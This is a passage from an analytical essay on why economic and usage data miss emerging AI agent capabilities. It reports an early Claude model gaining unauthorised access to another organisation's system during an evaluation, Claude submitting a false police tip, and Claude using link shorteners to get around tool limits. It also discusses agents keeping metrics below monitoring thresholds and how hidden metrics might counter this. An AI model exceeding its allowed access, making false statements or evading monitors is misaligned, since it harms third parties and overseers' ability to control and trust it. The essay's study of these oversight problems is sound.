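Anthropic says that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes this. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had shared its unpublished work with Claude. Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mestre calling the result "essentially the same finding". He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had given the search more guidance than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that Claude was not trained on users' transcripts and that the biology team cannot access them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence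 really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

If Anthropic is right, the earlier work in Copenhagen makes the finding less novel but doesn't weaken it as evidence of capability, because the agents still found the system independently in under a day. If people steered the agents towards it, the finding is much weaker evidence of capability. Yoon and colleagues report that the session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats by reading the DNA directly. That is good evidence of how the agents noticed the pattern, but the transcripts begin after people had chosen the enzyme family and written the brief. Publishing the brief, its earlier drafts and any abandoned searches would help settle the dispute.

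It is also unclear whether the discovery needed a group. One agent noticed the repeats, and a single agent working through the same tasks in sequence might have noticed them too. If the sessions averaged an hour each, that would have taken about 40 days. In that case, the group would have contributed only speed, which matters a lot in practice but doesn't meet Tomašev and colleagues' criterion. Anthropic could test this by giving a single agent the same brief and token budget as the group.

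### Work inside the developer

Anthropic formed its biology research group in spring 2026, but the public learned of the laboratory only on 18 September, when TechCrunch reported that the company had confirmed its existence. For several months, outsiders could not have known to look for biological discoveries by Claude. They found out because Anthropic wanted to publish. A company that planned to patent its results or trade on them would have reason to wait longer.

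Companies also use models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real computer system during a cybersecurity evaluation in January 2026. The model had no customers until its public release in February, so data on customer use could not have revealed what it could do in January.

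Ordinary improvements can stay hidden in the same way. Claude Code got better in late 2025 at the hardest tasks Anthropic's own staff gave it, but outsiders learned this only when Anthropic published its autonomy study in February 2026. If a developer withholds its best model for six months, that adds six months to the delays from adoption, data collection, publication and confirmation. The model may also matter most during those months, if the developer is using it to build the next one.

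### Models on private machines

When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model. The developer has no record of what people do with their copies. Meta announced in March 2025 that people had downloaded its "open-weight" Llama models more than a billion times, but download counts are a poor measure of how much work the models do.

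Open-weight models seem to be rare among the prominent commercial agents in the AI Agent Index. But the index leaves out companies' internal systems, where a firm with confidential data has the best reason to run a model on its own machines.

Data on tools can fill part of this gap, because an agent may download a public tool whichever model it runs on. *How are AI agents used?* traced downloads from one software library by location and found about half of all use in the United States, about 20% in Western Europe and about 5% in China. One tool for executing financial trades had most of its downloads in Cyprus. That information would be useful to a regulator there who had no access to model providers' logs. But the library mainly serves Western users, so its data probably understate use in China, and they miss agents that use only private tools.

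Surveys of workers and firms can cover open-weight models, but only if respondents know about the AI and are willing to mention it. Employment statistics can also reflect the use of these models when the effects are large enough to change hiring. Both could miss a group of agents running on one person's computers.

### Incidents that take months to surface

People who use agents for fraud or hacking try to leave no evidence, so the first public sign of a harmful capability is often an incident report. These reports can take a long time to appear even when nobody is hiding anything.

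On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, claiming to remember seeing someone who matched a description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) explains that Claude had been generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators.

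| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The police called the delay "unacceptable". Most of it passed before Anthropic knew anything had happened, so a rule requiring prompt disclosure would have shortened it by at most 11 days. The police had received the tip on the first day but could not have known that an AI system had written it.

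The January break-in took even longer to find. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude might have had internet access, and found three other incidents. That scan missed a set of transcripts containing the break-in, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged for signs of internet access. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic needed about seven months to find the break-in even with complete logs of its own evaluations, and nobody will run a similar search over the logs of a criminal group using an open-weight model.

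Incident reports are also hard to use as a measure of capability. Agents have long been able to fill in web forms, so the false tip reveals a gap in Claude's instructions and judgement but no new skill. The number of reports can rise because developers search harder, as Anthropic did in August. The published details are also often too thin for an outsider to judge what the agents achieved. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) omits the names of the affected organisations and some of the particulars, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These omissions are reasonable, but they remove much of what a researcher would need.

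### Economic value and danger

All of the economic signals give weight to a capability according to how often people use it or how much they pay. Danger depends on something else:

expected harm = number of uses × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose an index of the value of all the work agents do totals $10 billion a month and normally fluctuates by 2%, or $200 million. A group of agents then becomes able to shut down a hospital's computers for $1,000 an attempt. Criminals try it ten times in a month, succeed five times and cause $10 million of damage each time, or $50 million in total. The index rises by only $10,000, which is one twenty-thousandth of its normal fluctuation, so the CUSUM rule could not detect the change at any threshold. Better data on the value of agents' work would not help much, because the index would already be measuring it correctly.

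One can reply that a *broad* capability would be hard to hide because it is so useful. A patchwork AGI could by definition do a wide range of paid work, and its owners would want to sell that work. Agents able to break into a hospital's network could probably also test networks for paying clients. Running a very large number of agents would also require chips and electricity from suppliers.

This is a good argument about the long run. If many firms had access to general intelligence in a network of agents, at least one of prices, hiring and output would very likely change. The argument is weaker for the first few months, the period an early warning system is meant to cover. The enzyme search needed fewer than a thousand sessions, so a group can do something new without using a noticeable amount of hardware. An owner may also earn more by keeping an ability private. A trading firm, for instance,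 loses its advantage when competitors learn what its agents can do.

Safeguards can also keep dangerous capabilities from showing up in usage data. Anthropic restricts cybersecurity work in its released models, but the models in its cybersecurity evaluations ran without those restrictions. Customer data can therefore show little activity in the areas where the unrestricted model is most capable. Economic data may also miss a narrow ability that has few legitimate buyers. These data could eventually reveal general intelligence in a network and still miss the abilities that would do the most harm.

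### Staying below the threshold

The blind spots described so far are unintentional, but once a signal has consequences, the people and agents it measures have a reason to manipulate it. Wash trading already inflates counts of agents' payments. Tomašev and colleagues worry about agents doing the opposite and keeping a measured quantity artificially low.

Their argument starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. For example, a market might automatically suspend any pair of agents that makes more than 1,000 transactions in an hour. Suspended agents finish fewer jobs. If developers train agents on completed jobs, or owners keep the versions that complete the most, the surviving agents will tend to make 990 transactions an hour or spread the excess across sub-agents. This can happen without any agent understanding the rule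 or intending to evade it. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to evade such rules deliberately as well, slowing their bursts of activity to avoid triggering an automatic halt.

This is a prediction about future markets, but some related evidence exists. In October, Anthropic reported unintended actions in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Claude was getting past obstacles to a task rather than hiding from a monitor, but the difference may not matter much for monitoring, since an agent that treats an alarm as another obstacle will produce the same misleading data as one that is trying to hide.

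Tomašev and colleagues propose that monitors use changing and hidden metrics, as financial auditors do when they don't announce which invoices they will check. They also propose withholding details of the monitoring system from all agents in the market. Suppose a monitor has 20 measures, and agents have learned to look normal on ten of them. If the monitor always uses five of those ten, it never catches anything. If it instead draws five of the 20 at random each month, the agents will have learned all five only 1.6% of the time (252 of 15,504 possible draws). Agents would gradually learn more measures from being caught, so the monitor would need to keep adding new ones.

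If the triggers for intervention are secret, the public can't check whether the authority ignored an alarm or treated a favoured company more gently than its rivals. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that whoever runs the central infrastructure could be captured by powerful interests, or by the patchwork AGI itself. They want several independent bodies with the power to investigate, and overseers who remain accountable, but they don't explain how to reconcile this with keeping the triggers secret. Changing the metrics also interrupts the long, consistent data series that trend monitoring requires.

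A partial solution would be to keep secret only the rules that trigger an intervention, and only for a limited time. An authority could deposit each set of rules with an independent auditor before using it. After replacing the rules, the authority could publish them with a record of every alarm. Statistics that trigger nothing, such as payroll data, can stay public and fixed, because an accounting firm's agents gain nothing by distorting them.

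### Who holds the missing data?

Much of the missing information does exist, but different companies hold different parts of it.

| Holder | What it can record | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Agents' instructions, tool calls and messages | Work on other providers' models, and what happened afterwards |
| Cloud companies | Who rents computing power, and how much | What the computers are doing |
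| Payment networks | Payer, payee, amount and time | Whether an agent decided to pay, and what the work achieved |
| Marketplaces and code hosts | The finished work, and whether a client or team accepted it | Which agents or people produced it |
| Firms that use agents | The whole job, from request to result | Anything outside the firm |

Cloud companies are particularly important for tracking open-weight models, because many people who run these models rent the hardware. A cloud company could report a sharp rise in one customer's computing without reading the customer's data, although it couldn't tell whether the cause was a new group of agents or a new video service. It also couldn't report on models that people run on their own hardware.

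Current disclosure is mostly voluntary. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and a risk report every three to six months, and has begun publishing separate reports on its models' behaviour. Governments can also collect some data themselves. *How are AI agents used?*, whose author works at the UK AI Security Institute, tracked tools for financial transactions as part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities. The trial didn't need any company's permission because the tools were public.

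The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, gives frontier developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state. That deadline would not have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic found the false tip. The law also defines critical incidents narrowly, mostly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a tip in a spam folder would probably not count.

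Tomašev and colleagues want standard disclosures that cover incidents, capability evaluations and resource use. Licensed private auditors and insurers could compete to check these disclosures, under public safety goals. Shared databases of incidents and vulnerabilities would be open only to vetted overseers and approved monitoring systems, since a public list would also help attackers.

Privacy limits all of these proposals. Agents' logs contain medical questions, legal documents and passwords, and linking them to payments would reveal more than either source does alone. Publishing data only on large groups of similar activity protects individuals, but it leaves out the rare cases that an early warning depends on. It might be better to let an approved researcher send the provider a question and receive a single number, such as how many jobs a group of agents completed last month after a single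 agent had failed. The provider would still have to count honestly, so someone independent would need access to a sample of the underlying records.

Commercial secrecy is harder to work around, because the most informative fact a company could disclose, that a certain combination of agents can do something new, may also be the most valuable to its competitors. A company would lose less by reporting it confidentially to a regulator, but the public would then depend on the regulator to act, as it would with hidden metrics.

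Tomašev and colleagues would also make disclosure "scale-sensitive", so that small developers aren't overwhelmed by paperwork. This is sensible for most purposes, but a developer's size is a poor guide to how much harm its work could do. A company with five employees could afford a search as large as the one that found the enzyme system, and would probably fall below any threshold based on revenue or computing power. Any exemption for small developers should therefore exclude the few kinds of work, such as biology and cybersecurity, where a single cheap success could do great harm.
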